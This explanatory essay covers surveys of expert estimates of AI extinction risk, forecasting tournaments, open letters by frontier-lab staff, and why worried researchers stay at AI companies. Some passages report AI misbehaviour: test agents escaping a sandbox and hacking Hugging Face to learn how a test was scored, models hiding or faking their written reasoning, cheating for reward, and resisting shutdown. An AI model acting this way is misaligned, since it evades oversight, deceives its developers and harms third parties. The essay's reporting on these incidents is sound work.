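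Those outcomes include much more than extinction. A future in which people live comfortably but never achieve most of what they might have could count. One commenter noted that three earlier anonymous surveys found notably lower estimates on somewhat similar questions, so the group Bensinger chose may also have been unusually worried.

A newer survey used a question closer to the one AI Impacts asks. In February 2026, before a summit of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, 59 attendees put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The respondents were invited by the organisers and agreed to share their answers, so they can't represent every junior researcher in the field. Still, their median risk estimate is two and a half times the one from AI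 Impacts.

The gap probably has two explanations. People who have studied the arguments may understand a danger that others miss, and the field also attracts and keeps people who were already worried. Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that they fell roughly into those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried were also the least familiar with basic safety ideas. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, although it is central to the usual argument that AI could cause extinction. These results are also open to two explanations. Some experts may be calm because they don't know the arguments, while others may have heard the general claim, thought it silly and read no further.

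Field's result makes the general surveys weaker evidence of what AI experts think of the main argument. If most of them don't know the argument, their estimates, whether low or high, can't reflect a considered judgment of it.

Specialists also disagree with each other. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean asked 17 interviewees what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause an existential catastrophe, and what the safety movement had got wrong. Many expected the first human-level AI to be something like a larger language model with some additions. The standard story of a misaligned system taking over was popular, but some feared misuse or a gradual loss of human influence instead.

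They had different regrets about the movement. Some thought it had relied too much on theoretical arguments or put people off with extreme views. Others said it had helped the leading AI companies too much, neglected policy, or damaged its own cause by campaigning for a pause. Seventeen conversations are too few to show how common each opinion is, but they do show that people with a high p(doom) can disagree about what the disaster would look like and what to do about it.

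### Staff at the frontier labs

Nobody seems to have published a representative survey of staff at frontier labs, so outsiders can't tell whether Coxon's claim about what the people building AI believe describes most of the labs' engineers or mainly the safety teams he knew.

The nearest thing is the interview project Irving took part in, which the nonprofit Palisade Research released in the autumn of 2026. It covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some interviewees gave high odds, with Irving at about one half and Nanda at 10% or more. But Palisade had recorded only 22 people and released 12 of the interviews when SMARTmania wrote about them, and it says the sample isn't representative. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were the most likely to agree, and members of safety teams are over-represented.

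A proper survey of lab employees would be easy to design. A lab could let an outside organisation send every employee the AI Impacts question, guarantee anonymity and publish the response rate with the answers. Salespeople and lawyers might answer differently from the people who train models, so their results would need to be reported separately. Until somebody does this, the AI Impacts surveys are a poor substitute, because their published averages mix lab employees with a much larger number of academics.

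### Experts against superforecasters

AI researchers aren't necessarily good at predicting the future. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, ran a tournament lasting several months with 80 experts on various global risks and 89 superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. Those contests were mostly about political and economic questions that had an answer within a year or two. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Their median estimates of the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by then were about 2% and 12%.

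Here too, the medians don't show how much participants disagreed. Excluding the most extreme 5% at each end, their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI ranged from one in a million or less to 37%. They hardly converged, even though they had money at stake and months to persuade each other.

The institute then picked a smaller group of 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and paid them to read, discuss and question each other for eight weeks. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20%, against 0.12% for the sceptics, barely closer than at the start. But when the organisers asked about bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including some short of extinction, the medians were around 40% and 30%. The two sides apparently disagreed more about how soon AI could become so powerful than about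 whether powerful AI would be dangerous.

Timelines therefore matter a great deal. In 2025 the institute scored some of the early forecasts from its tournament and found that both the superforecasters and the experts had badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. An AI system did so in July 2025. The experts had given probabilities of 21% to 44% to the results that AI systems reached on three standard tests of AI ability, and the superforecasters had given 7% to 20%.

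The experts were less wrong and more worried than the superforecasters, but the institute's scores give only limited support for trusting the experts' view of extinction more. Across all the questions the institute could score, many of them unrelated to AI, the two groups did about equally well, and participants' accuracy had no clear relation to how worried they were about long-run risks. Still, the superforecasters were most surprised by progress in AI itself, which is a bad sign for their very low estimates because slow progress was one of the best reasons for calm.

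The groups' timelines have since moved closer together. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), based on the institute's regular LEAP panel, reports a median date for AGI of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century, and the definition is demanding, since the AI must beat a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The safety leaders' date of 2033 is much earlier, though they may have had an easier definition in mind.

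The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, if AI progress is rapid, the panel's experts also see about a 25% chance that two more of the world's largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. In late spring 2026 the institute asked its forecasters about AI killing at least a tenth of humanity. In an article that Insider.gr ran in Greek, Bloomberg called the institute's polls the best attempt available. Bloomberg's own answer to whether AI will kill everyone was that nobody knows, and that it probably won't, but the odds are worryingly high.

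Even forecasting specialists can describe a survey result wrongly. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel, it asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and their average guess was 23%. According to a discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the report first presented this as a 23% probability of the scenario. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the report after a blogger called titotal objected.

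### Can anyone know the odds?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't rely on any of these probabilities. Forecasters have to use personal judgement, because there are no earlier cases of AI destroying a civilisation and no tested theory of how it would happen. Insurers, by contrast, can predict car crashes from millions of earlier ones, and astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids because they understand how asteroids move. Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to think that AI researchers or forecasters have special knowledge that would make their judgement reliable.

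A good track record on elections doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates for rare disasters are accurate. Someone who gives probabilities of 60% or 80% for elections soon has enough results for others to check. But someone who gives 1% to each of a hundred disasters should expect only about one to happen, so even a lifetime of such forecasts would hardly show whether the right figure was 1% or 0.3%. If the disaster were extinction, nobody would be alive afterward to check the forecast.

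Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, similarly objects to Hubinger's estimate, arguing that a figure like 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim that no data support. This is a fair criticism of how newspapers use such figures, but Hubinger had marked his as opinion with the words "I personally think".

Asking language models instead of people doesn't get around the objection. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. Longer reasoning barely changed the models' estimates but widened their uncertainty, mostly towards higher risk. The models learned from text that people wrote, including a great deal about this question, so their answers are closer to a repetition of the human debate than to an independent opinion.

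Grace defended her surveys in the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, saying that people want to know what AI researchers think. A survey can show this even if the researchers know little about the risk of extinction.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the numbers are guesses, but nobody can act without making some guess. A government that lets companies train ever more capable systems is acting as though the risk is low enough to tolerate. It has no record of past cases to support that judgement either, so an estimate of 0.001% has no sounder basis than one of 10%. On this view, the surveys are useful mainly because they rule out the reassuring possibility that the people who understand AI have looked into the danger and agreed that it is negligible.

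This reply is an effective argument against complacency, but it doesn't much help a government choose between expensive policies. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were negligible, such as better defences against cyberattacks. Someone who takes a 10% risk seriously would want those too, and would probably also accept a costly delay in building more capable systems, which Narayanan and Kapoor would not support because of such an estimate. One of Hanania's readers thinks the exact figure hardly matters, because a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction would both justify trying to make the risk hundreds of times smaller.

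Another of his readers noticed that AI Impacts asks what people think will happen, so some of those who answer 1% may expect governments to step in before AI becomes too dangerous. If so, their low estimates are not a reason for governments to stay out. Similarly, an engineer might predict few deaths from flooding because she expects the town to repair its dam, and her forecast would not be a good reason to cancel the repairs.

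## How did public warnings spread from outside experts to company staff?

Unlike a private survey response, a signature on an open letter is usually visible to a researcher's colleagues, investors and bosses. Most signers of a March 2023 call to pause AI development worked outside the companies they were addressing. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of those companies signed their own statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. The employees asked for much less than the 2023 signers had, which helps explain why so many were willing to sign.

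| Statement | Who signed | What they wanted | What they risked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Over 30,000 people, few of them from frontier labs | At least six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Mostly ridicule |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Over 350 researchers and executives at first, including the heads of three labs | For the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority | Little, since it committed nobody to anything |
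| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Over 50,000 people, but no head of a leading lab | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Little for most, but a lab employee would be opposing the employer's goal |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff | For their employers to refuse certain military uses | Conflict with employers that were negotiating with the Pentagon |
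| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,134 lab employees on the first day, 1,324 by 2 August | US support for developing the means to slow down | Less than before, since OpenAI and Anthropic agreed |

### Outsiders go first

The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter the same month OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that others could verify. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The signers included Bengio, Musk, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and a few researchers from DeepMind.

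No lab paused. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Amodei saw little sense in slowing down then because the models of 2023 couldn't work coherently as agents or carry out serious cyberattacks. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, that same month. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought six months was far too short. Timnit Gebru and other AI ethics researchers objected that the signers were worrying about imaginary future minds while companies were already harming people.

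If the labs had agreed, OpenAI and its rivals would have borne the losses, and most of the signers would have lost nothing. So their signatures are poor evidence of how much they would have given up for safety.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it as heads of AI companies, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had announced that month that he was leaving Google. The statement didn't commit signers to any action, so the head of a lab could sign it and keep training larger models. Some critics suspected the executives of advertising how powerful their products were. Even so, employees of these companies who worried about extinction could now point to their own chief executive's signature.

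The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement of October 2025 was far more demanding. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories and described them as a bipartisan coalition. They included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The lab heads who had signed in 2023 did not sign this statement, which would have meant asking the government to ban what their companies were trying to build.

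### Staff side with a rival

Lab employees who criticised their industry in public had usually done so alone or in small groups, like the 13 current and former staff who, The Hill reported, signed "A Right to Warn" in 2024. In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter about the Pentagon's use of AI rather than extinction. They wanted their leaders to refuse, as Anthropic had, to let the Pentagon use their models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, both companies were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

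They thought officials were playing the companies off against each other by making each fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote. A public list of names was meant to counter it. If staff at Google and OpenAI can see that both groups object, neither company can so easily excuse itself by saying that the other will take the contract anyway.

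These signers took a bigger risk than most people who had signed the earlier letters, because they were asking their employers to turn down a powerful customer and publicly taking a competitor's side. Their letter showed that employees of rival labs could organise together. It doesn't show how many of them feared superintelligence, since someone who dismisses the idea of an AI takeover can still object to autonomous weapons.

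### What staff saw in 2026

Staff seem to have moved from concern about particular uses of AI to concern about its speed partly because AI had begun to do a large part of the labs' own work. On 4 June Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. It warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its successors without meaningful human oversight, and it called for a globally coordinated way to pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first frontier lab to call for this explicitly. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) mentions that OpenAI had used its GPT-5.6 Sol model to cut the cost of running its services by 20%.

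Good had imagined machines designing better machines in 1965, and staff could now watch an early version of this in their own offices. It was only part of what he had imagined, because writing code is different from deciding what to build. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These estimates are rough because Anthropic's own models made the ratings, but a rise of that size in six months would alarm anyone who already feared recursive self-improvement.

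Matthew Rahtz had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities at Google, but when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, he wrote that the recent pace had still shocked him. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent some new risk, and that they will eventually face a problem that takes longer to solve.

The second was a break-in by OpenAI's own agents in July, while the company was testing how well they could hack in a sealed-off computer environment, or sandbox. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, summarises what OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face and take the answers to the test.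 Axios adds that they also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own and reported it to the police, days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI tried to reassure people by saying that no model "planned for upcoming release" had taken part. This assurance did not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already been released. The company said it had deactivated, encrypted and locked away the other model, which it described as a research prototype it had never meant to sell.

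On 26 August OpenAI and METR each published a fuller account, showing that the incident was worse than it had first looked. METR found that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR also corrected the earlier account of their motive, concluding that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped its control on other occasions. Independent researchers said the company had known about some further incidents and not disclosed them. OpenAI didn't respond to a request for comment.

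The agents pursued a score, much as the boat in the video game had, but they had hacking tools and could work together. The incident is strong evidence that a leading lab can lose control of its agents without noticing. It is much weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone, because the agents were trying to get a test result and an ordinary company stopped them. Korman, who expects many survivable failures before any fatal one, could count this as a survivable one. Someone who agrees with Shapira would point out that the warning came from the victim and that the developer found out last.

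Company staff took the warnings seriously. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), nine employees said that people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had gathered to discuss what to do, and many agreed that companies were building AI too fast. Roy Bahat, who runs the investment firm Bloomberg Beta, said sober researchers who used to pride themselves on being even-handed were "now sounding terrified".

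The break-in probably didn't start the campaign for a slowdown. *Pacing the Frontier* was published only a week after OpenAI's disclosure, which left very little time for people at several competing companies to agree on a text. The AI commentator Andrew Curran, quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, thought attitudes among people he knew at the labs had begun to shift in June, as they watched new models in internal tests. This is one person's impression, but it fits the timing of Anthropic's report. The people who signed in July also didn't yet know about the 700 agents.

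### Pacing the Frontier

The statement came out on 28 July 2026, with support from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. In about 150 words, the signers say that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this isn't guaranteed. They say that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" that progress will then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Society may therefore need the option to buy time, they argue, but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone down together.

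They ask the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but don't specify what these tools are. Some experts who spoke to Nolan had in mind something like nuclear arms control, where each side accepts limits and can check that the others keep to them.

In July 2026, the signers wanted the option of a later pause but did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". People could support having the option without agreeing that there was already an emergency.

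A list copied on the first day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, of which 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total was 1,224 a day later and had reached 1,324 when Willison wrote about it on 2 August. The senior signers included:

- Amodei, with his fellow Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann
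- Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mark Chen, its chief research officer
- Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and Jasjeet Sekhon, its chief strategy officer
- Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI
- Sutskever, by then at his own company, Safe Superintelligence, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines

Hubinger and Nanda signed too, and so did Coxon, six weeks before he resigned.

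Most lab employees did not sign the statement. Andrew Trask divided each company's signatures on the first evening by its headcount on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind, or about 4% overall (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because some of the Google signers work in its cloud or hardware businesses. On the other hand, the headcounts include salespeople and lawyers, and many employees may not have heard of the statement on its first day. People who didn't sign may disagree, be too busy or dislike petitions, so the 4% can't be used in place of the missing survey of lab staff. But the worry does extend well beyond the safety teams, since the signers included recruiters, account executives and people who train the models.

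Almost a quarter of the first signers, 267 people, withheld their names. Anthropic's staff had little reason to fear a reprimand, since Amodei had signed the statement and the company supported it. Some signers may have worried about how future employers or strangers online would react, but their reasons aren't listed.

The comments some signers added show that people with different views supported the same request. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a deadly race and that "to survive, we must coordinate". David Clyde, who works on training OpenAI's models, was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was making catastrophe more likely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, by contrast, didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt at pacing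 could do more harm than good, but signed because a method researched in advance would be better than one improvised in a crisis. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead.

The signers agree that a slowdown might become necessary and that nobody could organise one today. Newspaper reports that more than a thousand insiders want to slow AI down therefore overstate what they agree on.

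Several of them also hoped that signing would make coordination easier, as the Google and OpenAI staff had in February. Schulman wanted to establish "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows about the concern and knows that everyone else knows. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in the United States and China, and at the various labs, saw that the others also wanted to slow down. This is plausible for the American labs but less so for China, because the signers who gave an employer worked overwhelmingly for four American companies.

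### What the endorsements were worth

OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly backed the statement. Anthropic said its research had shown the need for such tools. OpenAI was more guarded, saying that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Axios reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

The employers helped write the employee petition, which is unusual for a protest. Their help made signing safe, but it also produced a text that required nothing of the companies, since it asked only the US government to act. Schulman noticed this gap and said he would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. A defender of the petition could reply that the companies can't solve the problem without a government, because competition law may forbid them to agree on a slowdown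 among themselves.

OpenAI was also among the later signers of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that Microsoft and other companies published on 24 July to defend models that anyone can download and modify. Willison counts 235 companies behind it, but not Anthropic. The companies argued that outsiders can find flaws in an open model that its developers might miss or hide, and that relying on a few closed models concentrates power. These are good arguments, but a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and every strong open model lets more groups join the race that the other letter was about. It is possible to support both letters by keeping only the most advanced systems closed, though a government would then have to decide which systems those are.

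Soares thought the statement was progress but criticised its "softpedaling". He said that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that engineers who disagreed like this about a bridge would close it immediately, not begin a joint statement by mentioning better commutes. He also objected to the talk of security measures and oversight, which he considers useless against a self-improving superintelligence. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

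Mowshowitz agreed with most of this but defended the wording. He believed that many people would not have signed if the statement had used the word "stop", and that the organisers had said about as much as they could without losing so many important signers. He also thought the vagueness helped, because people could sign without accepting any particular view of the danger. They disagreed about the statement's purpose. A statement meant to tell the public how bad things are should be as blunt as its signers think the situation warrants, but broad support matters more than bluntness when the aim is to get a government to begin preparing.

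Two of Mowshowitz's readers disagreed about whether the letter could do even that. One argued that employee letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023, and that this one would have as little influence on Washington as the physicists' petitions had on nuclear weapons. The other, who sometimes talks to policymakers, had found such letters very useful. He said that officials know they can't judge the subject themselves, and that a credible public signal gives them cover to act.

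### From an option to a demand

By September, AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards, according to six people cited by The Irish Times. Some had formed groups such as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wanted stronger safeguards and a way for workers to act collectively. When Coxon resigned and criticised the labs in public, a colleague at Anthropic wrote in a group chat that the criticism was "what we've all been saying". Amodei and Altman soon called for slower development themselves.

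The same month, 22 researchers published a paper on a possible intelligence explosion. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, some of their tentative extrapolations suggested that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Extrapolation assumes the recent trend continues, so it can't settle the old doubt about whether Good's explosion would slow down. But 2028 was less than two years away, and the international tools the July signers had asked for did not exist.

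On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the argument inside the two companies had moved on to whether they could release their newest models at all. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to keep the most advanced models for internal use or stop training new ones.

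Her sources gave two main reasons. First, developers now train models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to get the reward, even by getting around a safety measure. Second, developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a false version to satisfy whoever was checking. One researcher expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

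An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. For example, the spokesperson said, Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work. As Mills quotes them, neither spokesperson disputed that many employees are worried.

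The report is good evidence of a serious argument inside both companies, because two dozen sources are a lot for a story of this kind. It is weaker evidence of how many employees are alarmed. The sources are anonymous, outsiders can't examine the tests they describe, and some of those "familiar with the internal debates" may not work at the labs. Worried people also have more reason to contact a journalist than others do. The companies together have around 16,000 staff on LinkedIn, so "many" could mean a small minority or most of the researchers.

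Anthropic's point about internal models is right whatever the numbers are. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face had never been released, and keeping it inside OpenAI did not prevent the break-in. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI had raised a related problem when he signed in July, writing that if rules apply only to public models, companies may move their most advanced work into private systems that outsiders can't inspect and only a few people can use.

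Politicians reacted to the Axios story within a day or so. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year, IBTimes UK reported, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees sounding the alarm.

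## Why do worried researchers stay at the companies building the technology?

Hubinger fears AI could kill everyone, but he still works at Anthropic. Insiders who share his worry mostly argue that the danger would be greater without them. They say safety research needs the strongest models, that a careful company should lead because otherwise a careless one will, or that insiders can change what a company does. Some add that the benefits of AI are worth some risk.

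Many of these researchers understood the danger before they joined. The Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, draws this conclusion about eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whom New York Magazine interviewed, and adds that they may even have joined because of the danger. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes taking a job helping to design Claude's character after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy investigating the hypotheses "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad".

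Others who stay are less frightened. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that catastrophic misalignment is plausible but unlikely. Wright (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* that some researchers at the two companies believe people will always be able to outsmart and control AI, however powerful it becomes.

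### The frominside.ai interviews

Palisade Research published 12 of its 22 video interviews with lab staff in September 2026 at frominside.ai. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the project's FAQ is broadly consistent with Coxon's view. Palisade admits that the 12 interviews aren't a representative sample, so they are good evidence of the reasons some insiders give, but not of how common those reasons are.

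Irving compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss, and Nanda, who is still at Google DeepMind, called his own estimate of at least 10% "ridiculously high". According to The Jerusalem Post, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an alignment research engineer at OpenAI, said the labs are racing each other "kind of blindfolded". He thought nobody knew whether people would end up curing cancer, losing every job or "maybe all dead".

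Nanda gave the clearest reason for staying. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that he would leave if he didn't believe his work was directly reducing the risk, and that he doesn't expect the companies to stop building these systems if he leaves. He is surely right about the companies, but that alone is a poor reason to stay, so his case depends on doing useful work that a replacement wouldn't do.

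Nanda is plausibly irreplaceable. When 80,000 Hours interviewed him, the host credited him with foundational results in the study of how models work internally. He had also mentored about 50 people, around seven of whom now do important work at frontier labs. It is less plausible that a graduate who has just been chosen for a safety job over a hundred similar applicants is irreplaceable.

Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers that they should certainly be suspicious of what she says, because a lab pays her. Jeffrey Ladish had already left Anthropic, and said he did so because AI development needs real government oversight. He also said he quit in 2022 to do research that could help policymakers understand how AI can evade human control, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He then founded Palisade. He is the only person from Anthropic in the series, so Palisade's only source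 on Anthropic is its own founder.

### Access to the strongest models

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that he had joined because he thought it would be "the best place in the world to do this research". He soon moved to Anthropic to do what Fortune (2024) called basically the same job. He had lost faith in OpenAI, but he evidently still wanted to do alignment research at a frontier lab.

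One practical reason to stay is access to the models. Outsiders can prompt a finished model, but they usually can't watch its training, alter it freely or see versions the company never releases. If dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable systems, a researcher who studies weaker ones may be solving the wrong problem.

*The People Who Know AI Best Are Quitting* (Noetel, 2026) compares this argument to spaceflight, where engineers can study a spacecraft's safety on the ground but can't really test it without going to space. The comparison also shows what is wrong with the argument, because a failed test of superintelligence might kill everyone, not just a crew. OpenAI plans to release each model and learn from its problems, which Noetel himself likens to approaching a cliff edge to see what the jump looks like.

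Researchers can do a good deal of this research without being employees, but only as much as the companies permit. In 2025 Palisade ran tests in which some models tried to avoid being shut down. At OpenAI's invitation, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the attack on Hugging Face. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. But Anthropic told its employees not to share the designs of its models with METR's staff, and METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings from a similar pilot.

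### Anthropic and the careful leader

Anthropic's founders made the best-known attempt to put a careful company at the front of the field. Dario Amodei had led OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and was its vice-president of research when he left in December 2020. His sister Daniela, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and several other colleagues left around the same time, and the group founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei has since said that they expected models to keep improving as developers used more computing power, but didn't think that more power alone would make the models safe. He has also said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

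In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that some of the most serious safety problems might appear only in models close to human ability, so it would need such models to work on them. It admitted that building them could also speed up a dangerous technology. As an example of restraint, it said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Claude came out in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT.

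In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic calls its strategy "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave the frontier to others. It also admits that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably build AI more cautiously and with less commercial pressure. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, made a bolder claim in the title of a September 2026 article, "you can't do safety from second place". *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) lists the article among its references.

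Amodei also hopes for what he calls a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a leader's good practices. There is some evidence for this. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within eight months. Anthropic was not the only influence, since the nonprofit now called METR had been promoting the idea to several labs. Rivals can also copy a company that weakens its commitments, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its pledge to pause.

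The founders were repeating an earlier argument. Altman had wanted someone other than Google to build powerful AI first, and people who had worked for him then decided that it should be someone other than OpenAI. Alberto adds a third case in *The Singularity Paradox*, saying that xAI's founders created it to stop Anthropic from winning. This simplifies Musk's motives, but it shows a weakness in the reasoning. Any group that trusts itself more than the current leader can use the same argument to start another company, and these groups can't all be right that they are the most careful.

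### What joining the race does to the risk

A made-up example shows when a careful company reduces the danger. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company leads and 20% if a careless one does. Suppose also that the chance of the leader being careful is 20% if the worried researchers stay out and 50% if they join.

- They stay out: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18%
- They join: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%
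- They join, and the faster race adds 3 points whoever leads: 0.5 × 13% + 0.5 × 23% = 18%

Joining cuts the risk by three points, but the faster race adds three back. The benefit of joining is the difference in risk between the two leaders multiplied by the change in the careful company's chance of leading. If a careful leader were only five points safer than a careless one, the benefit would be 1.5 points, and joining would make things worse. If a careless leader meant a 50% risk, the benefit would be 12 points, which would outweigh the three points of harm.

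Many researchers have estimated the overall risk. But nobody seems to have published a careful estimate of how much safer one leading company would be than another, how much a new company raises the odds that a safer one leads, or how much risk it adds by speeding up the race. There is some evidence about each, but researchers who choose a career based on this argument are still guessing at all three.

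Companies seem to differ in how careful they are. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that OpenAI's models have been involved in the most known worrying incidents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told them that the problem was in some sense specific to the company, and blamed very bad security and sloppy training. Mowshowitz argues in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Anthropic's technical staff show noticeably more understanding and responsibility than those at other labs, but still not nearly enough.

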